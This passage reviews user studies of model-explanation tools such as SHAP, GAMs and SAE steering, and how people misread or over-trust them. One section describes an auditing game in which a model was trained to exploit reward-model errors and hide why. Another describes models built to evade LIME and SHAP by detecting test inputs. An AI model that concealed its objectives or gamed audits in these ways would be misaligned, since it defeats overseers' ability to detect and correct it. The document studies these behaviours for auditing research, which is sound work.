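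Methods sometimes conflict because they answer different questions. In the earlier job tenure example, SHAP gave −4 when it compared the applicant with approved applicants. A gradient-based method would give +2, because one more year in her job would raise her score by 2 points. Both values are correct despite their opposite signs. She needs the +2 to learn what would raise her score and the −4 to learn why she fell short.

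The relevance test can settle such conflicts. When two methods are supposed to answer the same question, the tool can check them against the model. To find out whether the bankruptcy counted towards the denial, it can rerun the application without the bankruptcy and measure which way the score moves. A tool could do this automatically whenever its methods give a top feature opposite signs.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a different remedy, which is to train models so that explanation methods agree more. The developer can then control how much the methods disagree. Users would see fewer confusing charts, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, and methods designed for different questions should give different results. Noisy output from a single tool can also mislead its user, even when that user is an AI agent auditing a model.

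### What selection can hide

Filtering for relevance requires somebody to know already what is relevant. Suppose the loan model has learned to give lower scores to applications submitted at night. A loan officer wouldn't consider the hour of submission relevant, so a filter based on her preferences would play down the feature she most needs to see. Sokol and Flach point out that people tend to ignore information that conflicts with their beliefs, so an explanation should fit what they already think, but that an explanation containing only what they expect teaches them nothing.

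A filter that removes whatever looks out of place can also keep a tool from answering the user's question. If an auditor asks whether the model relies on anything it shouldn't, she will see the same reassuring list whether or not the model does. For her question, the tool should instead select whatever looks abnormal.

The usual response is to show a selection and keep the rest available on demand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, but didn't test this. Wang and colleagues tested a similar design in one version of their smartwatch display, which hid the explanation behind a button whenever the system was confident in its suggestion. Twenty-eight of the 44 participants wanted more control over the length of explanations, but 30 complained about the extra effort. Compared with no explanation, explanations that were always visible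 raised trust and satisfaction, while this version had no detectable effect on either.

An auditor has more at stake than someone choosing a playlist and will put up with a click. But she has to suspect something before she clicks, and the filter may have removed the information that would have made her suspicious. Letting her search for any feature by name is not enough either, although it would help users who ask about a feature missing from a fixed list of top factors.

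The tool should therefore also show how much it has hidden. SHAP scores add up to a known total, so the tool can calculate the sum of the hidden ones, but large scores can cancel out in that sum. If an applicant's score is 0.21 below average and the three visible features account for 0.18 of that, the hidden scores must add up to −0.03. They could still include −0.13 for the hour of submission, offset by +0.10 for everything else. It is safer to show the largest hidden score and its feature as well, however irrelevant the feature seems. An auditor who sees "hour of submission: −0.13" under the chart has a reason to open the full list.

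## Reading the output correctly

An auditor who sees "hour of submission: −0.13" under a chart has to know what the number measures and what it implies about the model. She can get either wrong even if the software works correctly. The most detailed evidence on this comes from machine-learning practitioners, who ought to be good at reading such output.

### Six faults in a census dataset

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company try to find faults using an interpretability tool. The data described people in the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether each earned more than $50,000. Each participant got a notebook with the data and the model, a printed tutorial and one tool chosen at random. Six used GAMs, and five used SHAP on a model made of decision trees. Six of the ten questions they answered gave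 them a chance to notice a fault.

| Fault | How it entered the session | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A question asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 misclassified people | 8 |
| Badly filled missing values | 10% of the high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
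| Redundant features | Two columns recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in bands such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" counted as different | 1 |

Participants found 2.5 of the six faults on average, according to the paper, though the counts in its table add up to 29, or 2.6 per participant. The marking was lenient, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted. The questions nearly gave away the two faults that most participants noticed. The other four faults were in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 chances. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

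Filling in missing values can create a spike in a model's curve for age. Suppose 1,000 people in the data really are 38, and 300 of them are high earners. If another 1,000 high earners of other ages have their missing ages filled in as 38, the share of high earners at 38 rises from 30% to 65%. The model then learns to predict high incomes at exactly that age, which produces the spike.

One GAM user saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, declared "All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7 out of 7. Both had read the chart correctly, because the model did favour people aged 38. The test couldn't have exposed the fault, since the model had learned the spike from the same data. They needed to ask why anyone's income would jump at 38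 and drop again at 39.

Redundant features mislead in a less obvious way, by dividing one factor's importance among several scores. If education as a whole deserves a score of 0.6 and the model splits its influence evenly between two education columns, each gets 0.3, and both rank below a feature with 0.4. A reader who takes the ranking at face value will underestimate education's importance.

### Over-trust and disuse

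Research on automation distinguishes misuse (relying on a tool too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Kaur and colleagues saw both, but misuse was much more common. Most participants were excited about the charts and took them at face value, and some used them to explain away things that should have worried them.

Two participants, by contrast, doubted the tools. One complained that the GAM software provided no interpretation: "This is not an explanation system. It's a visualization." The other, who used SHAP, couldn't fully understand how it calculated its scores, wanted to go back and check every earlier answer, and eventually asked whether it was an interpretability tool at all.

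The SHAP user had also noticed that the charts had different scales. A score of 0.7 fills 70% of an axis that ends at 1 but only 23% of one that ends at 3, so bars of the same length can represent very different scores. Many participants missed this and misjudged how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. "Disuse" may be an unfair name for the SHAP user's decision to give up on the chart, because the doubts were well founded. But giving up on it didn't reveal the faults in the data either.

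*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021) reports a small qualitative follow-up study at the bank ING, with ten data scientists in the main sessions. Unclear charts were among the main influences on participants' trust. When participants couldn't understand a chart, they relied on intuition and became suspicious of the explanation, the data and the model. Some wanted to consult other stakeholders before trusting an explanation. Both samples are too small to show whether confusion more often leads to suspicion or to misplaced trust, and tool builders should expect both.

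### Charts with rearranged feature names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. Participants saw ready-made charts instead of exploring in a notebook. For 97 of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the features with the least influence appeared to be the most important and vice versa. (Such charts are also useful as a control condition when testing a tool.)

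| Measure | Effect of rearranging the names | GAMs compared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the charts | None detected | Higher |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | None detected | Higher |
| Mental effort | None detected | Lower |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | None detected | No difference detected |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower | Lower, but only with rearranged names |
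| Suspicions voiced about the data, model or tool | None detected | No difference detected |
| Rating of the model's readiness for deployment | None detected | No difference detected |

It isn't surprising that reading accuracy stayed the same. A typical question asked for the third most important feature "according to the explanation system", which people can read off a chart even if its content makes no sense. The other results are more worrying, because people seem to have blamed the model for a fault in the chart. Those who saw rearranged feature names had less confidence in the model, so they did respond to the content, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did.

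Few people in any group said that something looked wrong, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for deployment. Some made up explanations for what they saw. One participant with a rearranged SHAP chart concluded that "white race indicates high income which makes actual sense". Another, with a normal chart, thought the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit.

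The advantage of GAMs in the survey is good evidence that some charts are easier to read than others. It's weaker evidence about the methods themselves, because the survey compared one GAM library with one SHAP library, each with its own charts and underlying model. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately, and more accurate readers tended to rate the model as less ready.

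Users can read off the third bar without knowing what it measures. Every chart had a score axis with a title such as "Shap value". Although all participants had access to a tutorial, only 5.6% could accurately describe this axis for charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% could for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half didn't understand it at all, and many of them thought the score was the model's prediction or the label in the data. Others just repeated the title.

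### What a score of +0.7 means

The SHAP scores in the earlier loan example were in units of probability, so −0.15 meant 15 percentage points. For models that predict yes or no, however, many tools give the scores in log-odds, and the chart can look exactly the same. If p is the probability of a yes,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 0.5, negative below it, and positive above it. SHAP scores in log-odds still add up to the model's log-odds output, starting from a base value in the same units. But a given change in log-odds doesn't always change the probability by the same amount.

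| Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after adding 0.7 | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 2.7 | 0.94 | +0.06 |

Even within a single chart, the same score can correspond to different changes in probability. Suppose the base value is −1.1 in log-odds and there are only two features, with scores of +3.1 and +0.7. The prediction is 2.7, a probability of 0.94. Adding the +0.7 first raises the probability by 15 percentage points, while adding it last raises it by 6. The scores don't divide up the probability, so neither figure is the feature's "real" share, and reading 0.7 as 70% is wrong in either order.

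An example SHAP chart in Baghele's thesis has a base value of −0.08 and a prediction of −0.26. These values can't be probabilities because they are negative. If they are log-odds, as is usual for such models, the probability fell from 48% to about 44%, a much smaller change than someone unfamiliar with the units might guess.

The best fix depends on the reader. Odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, so "doubles the odds" is correct for both rows of the table. That wording suits a data scientist who is used to odds. For a loan officer, the tool could calculate the scores in probability from the start. The SHAP library can do this for models made of decision trees, but only with the slower version of TreeSHAP, which needs a comparison group. At a minimum, the chart should label its units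 and show the base value and the prediction as probabilities.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tried to find out why practitioners use these tools so poorly. They proposed that the reason was bounded rationality, the theory that people have limited time, attention and information, and so tend to stop at an answer that seems good enough. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five conditions and asked them multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. Two groups had GAM or SHAP charts, and two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool. The control group had to find or write code to get any charts.

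| | Control | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the five questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

People with charts answered about five times as fast but were up to 17 percentage points less accurate. The four groups with tools averaged between 41% and 44%, only slightly above the 40% expected from picking at random, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

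These results are strong evidence that ready-made charts didn't help, but weaker evidence that this was because people settled for plausible answers. If they had, they should have chosen plausible options more often than chance. Three of the five options were plausible in some way, so random choice would produce 60% plausible answers. The groups with tools chose a plausible option in 280 of 470 answers, which is also about 60%. Some participants may have reasoned carefully and fallen for a misleading option while others guessed, and averages can't separate the two. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that time, effort and their other measures may not capture bounded rationality in this setting.

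The control group could also get explanations, through hints. These contained links, some code and, for at least one question, the same kind of chart that the other groups saw immediately. Members of the control group used three hints on average, and they read more documentation and wrote more code than the other groups. So the experiment mostly compared explanations people had to seek out with explanations already on the screen. This resembles the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people who had to wait, ask or choose first were less likely to accept bad advice. The control group must have spent some of its extra 15 minutes producing output rather than thinking about it, though producing a chart may also teach people what is in it.

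Researchers could test bounded rationality more directly by showing everyone the same charts and varying only the reward for a correct answer. If accuracy rose with the reward, lack of effort would be a large part of the problem. Otherwise, people probably couldn't read the charts even when they tried.

### The illusion of understanding

Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Chromik and colleagues applied this idea to explanations of AI in 2021. Because people can overestimate their understanding, it is important to separate perceived understanding (how well they say they understand) from measured understanding (how well they answer questions with known answers).

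The sessions with 11 data scientists fit the idea well, since the participants were highly confident and missed most of the faults. The illusion broke down for the SHAP user who began to doubt every earlier answer after trying to work out the scores. The survey of 197 people fits less well, because those who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). Participants in the survey also described the axes but didn't rate their understanding again afterward, which would have shown whether explaining the charts made them less confident.

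In the 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues found instead that less accurate participants tended to be more confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25). The two results can both be true because the survey tested whether people could read a value off a chart, while the experiment tested what they concluded about the data and the model. The experiment's correlation also pooled all five conditions. The control group was more accurate and less confident than the others, which could produce a negative correlation even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated within each group.

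A user's confidence may be a fair guide to whether they can read a chart, but a tool builder shouldn't use it to judge whether they have drawn the right conclusion.

### Popular tools and hidden limits

Some people trust a tool because others use it. One SHAP user in the 2020 sessions reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another didn't fully understand SHAP values, but knew that the tool was popular and assumed its makers had a good reason for using log-odds. Baghele describes this as a positive correlation between a tool's popularity and people's confidence in it, but Kaur and colleagues report only remarks by participants. A few people clearly used popularity as an excuse not to check. Nobody can tell from these remarks how much popularity matters in general, because everyone in the study used a well-known tool. Researchers could find out by giving the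 same chart to two groups and telling only one that it came from a popular library.

Another explanation is that the display doesn't show what the method can't do. Some survey participants expected the tools to check automatically for social bias in the data or for unfair outcomes, which Kaur and colleagues say no interpretability tool could do at the time. Someone who believes this could easily take a missing bar for race as evidence of fairness, which isn't a safe inference.

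Baghele cites two studies in which hidden limits could do damage. Lakkaraju and Bastani produced explanations that closely matched the predictions of a bail model but didn't accurately reflect its use of race and gender. People who saw these explanations trusted the model, while people without them didn't. Slack and colleagues showed that someone could build a biased model whose bias LIME and SHAP fail to reveal. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, and a model that can distinguish these from real data can make unbiased predictions on them. In one demonstration with German credit data, an irrelevant feature appeared to be the most important, although the model relied on gender.

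Reading the chart more carefully would not have caught this, because nothing in it looked wrong. The spike at 38, by contrast, was visible to anyone who thought to question it. Better motivation might help users question the spike, but in this case the user needs a warning about the method or an independent check of the model.

### When a language model explains the chart

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a language model can help people read charts. The 128 participants, recruited online, went through seven charts twice, once with only the chart and a description of the use case, and once with text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added. Half saw the version with text first. The charts included SHAP plots, a LIME chart and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. The language model received an image of each chart and some background about the predictive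 model. Its text explained how to read the chart, what it showed in this case and what followed from it in practice.

With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26 points. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and it rose more among people who used explanation tools less often. But 26% of participants rated their understanding lower with the text than without it.

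Truss and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the charts better. They acknowledge this and suggest that a logical-sounding text could just as easily have created an illusion of understanding as real understanding. The evidence for a gain in trust is also weak. When they used only each participant's first pass through the charts, which rules out any influence of one version on the other, the gain in perceived understanding stayed at 0.35, but the gain in trust fell from 0.26 to about 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the loss of significance to the lower precision of the smaller comparison. But the standard error was 0.11, so a gain of 0.26 would still have been significant.

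The time people spent on each page suggests that many hardly read the text. The explanation of the circuit board was nearly 200 words long, which would take most people more than 40 seconds to read. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including looking at the heat map and entering the ratings. Without the text, the median was slightly longer, at 16.0 seconds. Yet the explanation of this chart produced the largest gain in perceived understanding of all seven. Some people may have picked out the one line they needed, such as the meaning of the colours. Others may have felt better informed just because there was an explanation.

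In an earlier validation sample, from October 2025, 63 people used the same charts with texts by an older model, GPT-4o. Their ratings rose by about as much as in the main sample, 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust. But their median time per page nearly doubled, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, compared with a 6% rise in the main sample. Truss and colleagues call this a genuine discrepancy and don't claim to explain it. If the texts worked by teaching people to read the charts, the group that spent much longer on each page should probably have gained much more. The two samples read different texts, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

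Text can improve measured understanding, as TalkToModel did for healthcare workers. But TalkToModel runs operations on the predictive model itself, while the language model in this experiment worked from a picture of a chart and some background. The language model may misread the chart, and if the chart misrepresents the predictive model, its text will repeat the error. The researchers compared the texts with explanations by experts before showing them to anyone, but a product that generates texts on demand can't do this for every chart.

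### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Tutorials are the usual remedy, but they aren't enough. Everyone in the 2020 sessions had a printed tutorial, yet Kaur and colleagues doubted that participants had absorbed it well enough to interpret the charts. The study had no group without a tutorial, so it may still have helped a little.

GAM charts, which are simpler than SHAP charts, were easier to read in the survey. But in the 2024 experiment, where the questions required conclusions about the model, people using GAM charts did about as badly as people using SHAP charts.

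Interactive features did no better than static charts. In Kaur and colleagues' study, people using them spent no more time, made just as many mistakes and found the work more tiring, although the researchers had expected deeper engagement and more accurate answers. One What-If Tool user complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Interaction may still help in other forms, since a single control that lets users answer their question would be much easier to use than either of these dashboards.

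The texts that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote included **worked readings**, which take the user through one example. The evidence for these readings is therefore limited to perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues recommend also using comprehension checks and error-detection tasks when the stakes are high, and builders who add such texts should follow this advice.

**Captions that state a method's scope** are promising because they put the warning where the user is looking. The text for the circuit board explained that the heat map showed where the model had detected an anomaly but not why the anomaly had occurred. PatchLens also states the scope of its results where it displays them. But researchers tested both captions only as part of larger packages, and no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of such a caption.

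**Prompts to doubt** have some indirect support from the apartment warning that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested. A vaguer prompt may help less. The 2020 survey ended with a question about whether the model was ready for deployment, partly to encourage critical thinking, and most people still gave it a high rating. Again, there was no comparison group that didn't see the question. Warnings probably work best when they name something specific to check and appear only when needed, because people soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on every chart.

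A tool could generate some of these warnings itself. It could compare each point on a curve with its neighbours and print "predicted income is much higher at 38 than at 37 or 39" next to the spike, along with the number of people at each age. The user would have a specific irregularity to explain before moving on. Builders can write such checks only for kinds of faults they already know about, but missing values, redundant columns and duplicate categories are common enough to be worth the effort.

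## Whether people do their task better with the tool

People can understand a tool's output correctly without it changing what they do. A data scientist may fully understand a warning about the spike at 38 and release the model anyway. A loan officer may see from a chart that debt counted most against an applicant, then refuse the applicant just as she would have without the chart. To find out whether a tool makes a difference, an evaluation has to compare what its users do with what they would have done without it.

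### Uplift and the comparison it needs

Uplift is how much better a user does a task with the tool than the same kind of user does without it:

uplift = average performance with the tool − average performance without it

Researchers usually estimate a tool's effect on performance by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. If the tool explains an AI's advice, people in the group without it might still see the advice, or they might work without any AI help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People on their own were right 51.1% of the time, the AI on its own 87.0%, and people working with the AI 74.6%. People were therefore 23.5 percentage points more accurate with the AI than on their own, but 12.4 points less accurate than the AI alone. Neither difference isolates the effect of the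 explanations, which requires a control group that sees the same AI predictions without them.

Bansal and colleagues list eight studies of this kind, and people and AI together did not beat the AI alone in any of them. When the AI is that much better than the people, they do best by accepting everything it recommends. An explanation that makes them more compliant will then raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from it.

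Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose checking how much people could gain before running an experiment. Suppose 80% of a bank's applicants would repay, so an officer who approves everyone is right 80% of the time. If the best possible use of the applications would make her right 92% of the time, she could gain at most 12 points over that policy. But suppose a perfect reasoner who saw only the officers' current decisions could be right 90% of the time. Then the information in the applications that the officers' decisions don't already reflect is worth only 2 points, and an explanation can't be expected to help much.

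Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from an applicant's data and the model's prediction adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has both. When real people make decisions about applicants, such an explanation can help only because they overlook or misjudge some of that information. An interpretability tool should be more helpful to someone looking for a fault in the model, because they need facts about the model that an application doesn't contain.

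### Deciding with an AI's advice

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that accepting all its advice wouldn't make people more accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

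One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that counted most towards the predicted answer, and sometimes also those that counted towards the opposite answer. For the logic questions, they were written arguments adapted from a test preparation book.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted words supporting its predicted answer. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks. Highlights chosen by a human expert did no better than automated ones.

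The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8. For illustration, if an explanation raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42 and lowered it by 10 on the 8, each person would on average gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.80. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes there easy to spot and learned to rely on it less.

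More recent evidence also suggests that the average benefit is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks and measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
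|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI advice against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Only the second row measures how much the explanations improve people's performance. In the beer task, where the standard deviation was about 5 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be less than half a percentage point. Even that may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and sets of similar examples. Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the model's output, and his results don't cover searching for faults in a model.

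Professionals don't necessarily gain more from these tools than online workers do, even on the kind of case they handle at work. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts judged real past transactions. Seeing explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter did not improve their decisions compared with seeing only the model's score.

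In a second experiment, on a task designed to resemble matching research papers to reviewers, participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made worse decisions than people without them, though most believed the highlights helped. Highlighting similar passages in the two documents being matched did help. These highlights are directly relevant to whether the documents match, although they don't explain the model.

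Explanations may also help people decide when to use the AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first saw an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, which improved their delegation. An experiment would not measure this benefit if participants had to make every decision themselves.

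### Finding a fault nobody has named

A model may rely on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer. For example, a model that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand may rely on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal this kind of fault to people who don't already suspect it.

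The researchers added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and checked that the resulting models relied on it. Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

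| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, which highlights influential pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests reliance on concepts the user names | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV did have some effect, since their users rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. But the faulty model still got a 3, which is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a release. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rated it below 3. TCAV tests only the concepts somebody supplies, so an auditor who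 doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to test for it.

The explanations were part of the problem. For the dog-breed task, Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad's output on tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a measure that scores identical images 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. SmoothGrad scored 0.76 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that ignored it. Someone who read these maps perfectly would therefore tend to suspect both models of relying on the tag.

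*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals. But it proposes a way to evaluate the methods themselves, and people may still miss a clue in an explanation.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and hidden from them. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes one such game, played by four teams of researchers. Anthropic had trained a version of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors.

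The organisers invented 52 scoring errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why it did so. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned the general objective of exploiting such errors.

The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. They could investigate freely at first. Then the organisers gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and which other behaviours had the same cause. Three teams answered correctly, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not.

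Teams chatted with the model and asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the beginning of its answer as a secret note to see how it would continue. Some used SAEs. The breakthrough came when a team found the few training documents that described the errors. It could then read the list of errors there or ask the model for everything it had learned about them.

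One researcher on the most successful team used an SAE to find these documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a text about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features, one of which responded strongly to training documents about reward models' errors. Anthropic later entered the same text into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. The search found the documents equally well, so the SAE had no clear advantage at this step.

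SAEs did better in a second test. When the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, a search for documents similar to the recipe finds only other recipes. But the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward models' errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features helped cause the chocolate to appear, which a search of the training data can't show. However, the researchers already knew the hidden objective, so the test doesn't show that an auditor would have picked out the right features.

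The game can't measure how much SAEs help, because the teams differed in their members as well as their access. Even the apparent importance of training data rests on one team's failure. A proper comparison would give many teams the same data and randomly assign SAEs to half of them. That would be expensive with human researchers, but AI agents can now play such games repeatedly. Anthropic says its work so far doesn't establish whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

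### Correcting a model by steering it

Once users have found a fault, they may want to fix it. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Their tool shows how much each SAE feature contributed to a prediction and lets users adjust the features with sliders. This adjustment is known as activation steering:

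new activation = old activation × (1 + m)

The slider sets m between −1 and 1. At −1 the feature is off, at 0 it is unchanged, and at 1 it is twice as strong.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of them new to steering, worked on two faults in CLIP during sessions of about 40 minutes. In one, words written on an image made the model misidentify what the image showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted its predictions towards lower-status jobs. Participants first explored the features and their contributions without the sliders, then got the sliders as well.

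Seven of the eight participants recognised the problem with the written words, and all eight recognised the gender bias. All of them corrected the predictions in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second.

These numbers don't show that people did better with the tool. The study had no control group, and participants had no way to change a prediction before they got the sliders. Participants always did the second task last, so practice may explain why it took fewer attempts. The faults were also fairly easy to see in the images, and one participant asked for a problem they couldn't have solved on their own.

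Correcting a prediction also required very little understanding, because the tool displayed the true label and participants could keep adjusting until the prediction matched it. One participant fixed the first task in four attempts without recognising the problem or the feature responsible. Another strengthened features related to bananas and cities to get the answers "Banana" and "Berlin". Only one of the eight correctly understood what the slider did. Participants also corrected only individual images, which is much less than repairing CLIP. Several warned that a change might not generalise to other images or might damage other predictions.

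The interviews suggest that steering changes how people investigate. All eight participants tested at least one possible cause by changing a feature and observing the result, and six stated a hypothesis first. Six said afterward that they based their trust on how the model responded. That is a better basis than plausibility, which led people in earlier studies to accept misleading charts. But testing ideas doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the heartbeat study, the editor didn't detectably reduce mistaken agreement.

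### Experts' labels against automated ones

Users of SAE-based tools depend on the features' labels, so it matters which source produces the best ones. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from three sources for 27 features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Interpretability researchers wrote one set after testing prompts and steering the model on Neuronpedia. An AI agent with similar tools wrote another. The third came from Delphi, an automated pipeline that shows a language model examples of text that activates a feature and asks for a description.

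The headline result is 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The experts' figure is their score on one test, while the other two are averages over three tests, so the figures aren't comparable. The experts also did worse on the same measures, but the gap between the averages is much smaller than that between the headline figures.

| Score | Experts | AI agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
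| Detection: can a language model use the label to predict which sentences activate the feature? | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing: can it use the label to predict which tokens do? | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding: a score based on numerical representations of text | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

Detection and fuzzing measure how well a language model can apply a label as a rule. They don't directly measure whether the label is true or whether it helps anyone understand the model. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. For another feature, the expert's label said that it makes words related to applications more likely as the next token. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

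Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were more accurate and that the scoring model misinterpreted the qualifications in them. This is plausible for some features, and their review of another set of Delphi's labels found faults in 19 of 50. But the experts wrote their labels to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, so a better rating on those criteria isn't independent evidence that the labels were more accurate. Some of the experts' labels may have been worse. People or a stronger language model could test this by making predictions from the same labels.

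Parkhamchuk and Payne also see the results as weak evidence that many SAE features can't be described neatly in one sentence. The low scores don't show that Neuronpedia failed to help the experts, since no experts wrote labels without it.

### Why the uplift is so small

In some tasks, people already do well enough that explanations add little. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data from Bansal's review tasks and found that the explanations offered almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected. Explanations changed accuracy in those tasks by between −2 and +1 percentage points. For fake hotel reviews, which people judge badly on their own, explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. But the AI was also far better than people at spotting fake reviews, so explanations could have raised accuracy there just by making people agree with it more. Researchers can test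 whether people already do well enough that explanations would add little by first measuring how they do without them.

Unfaithful explanations clearly contribute to the problem in fault-finding, where SmoothGrad highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. Their role in decision-making is less clear. In the hotel study, LIME's highlights raised accuracy by 10 points and random highlights raised it by 7, with overlapping confidence intervals, so much of the benefit may not have depended on what the highlights marked. Bansal's expert highlights don't settle the question either, because the expert picked words that supported an answer without knowing whether the AI had relied on them. Those highlights may have been sensible but unfaithful.

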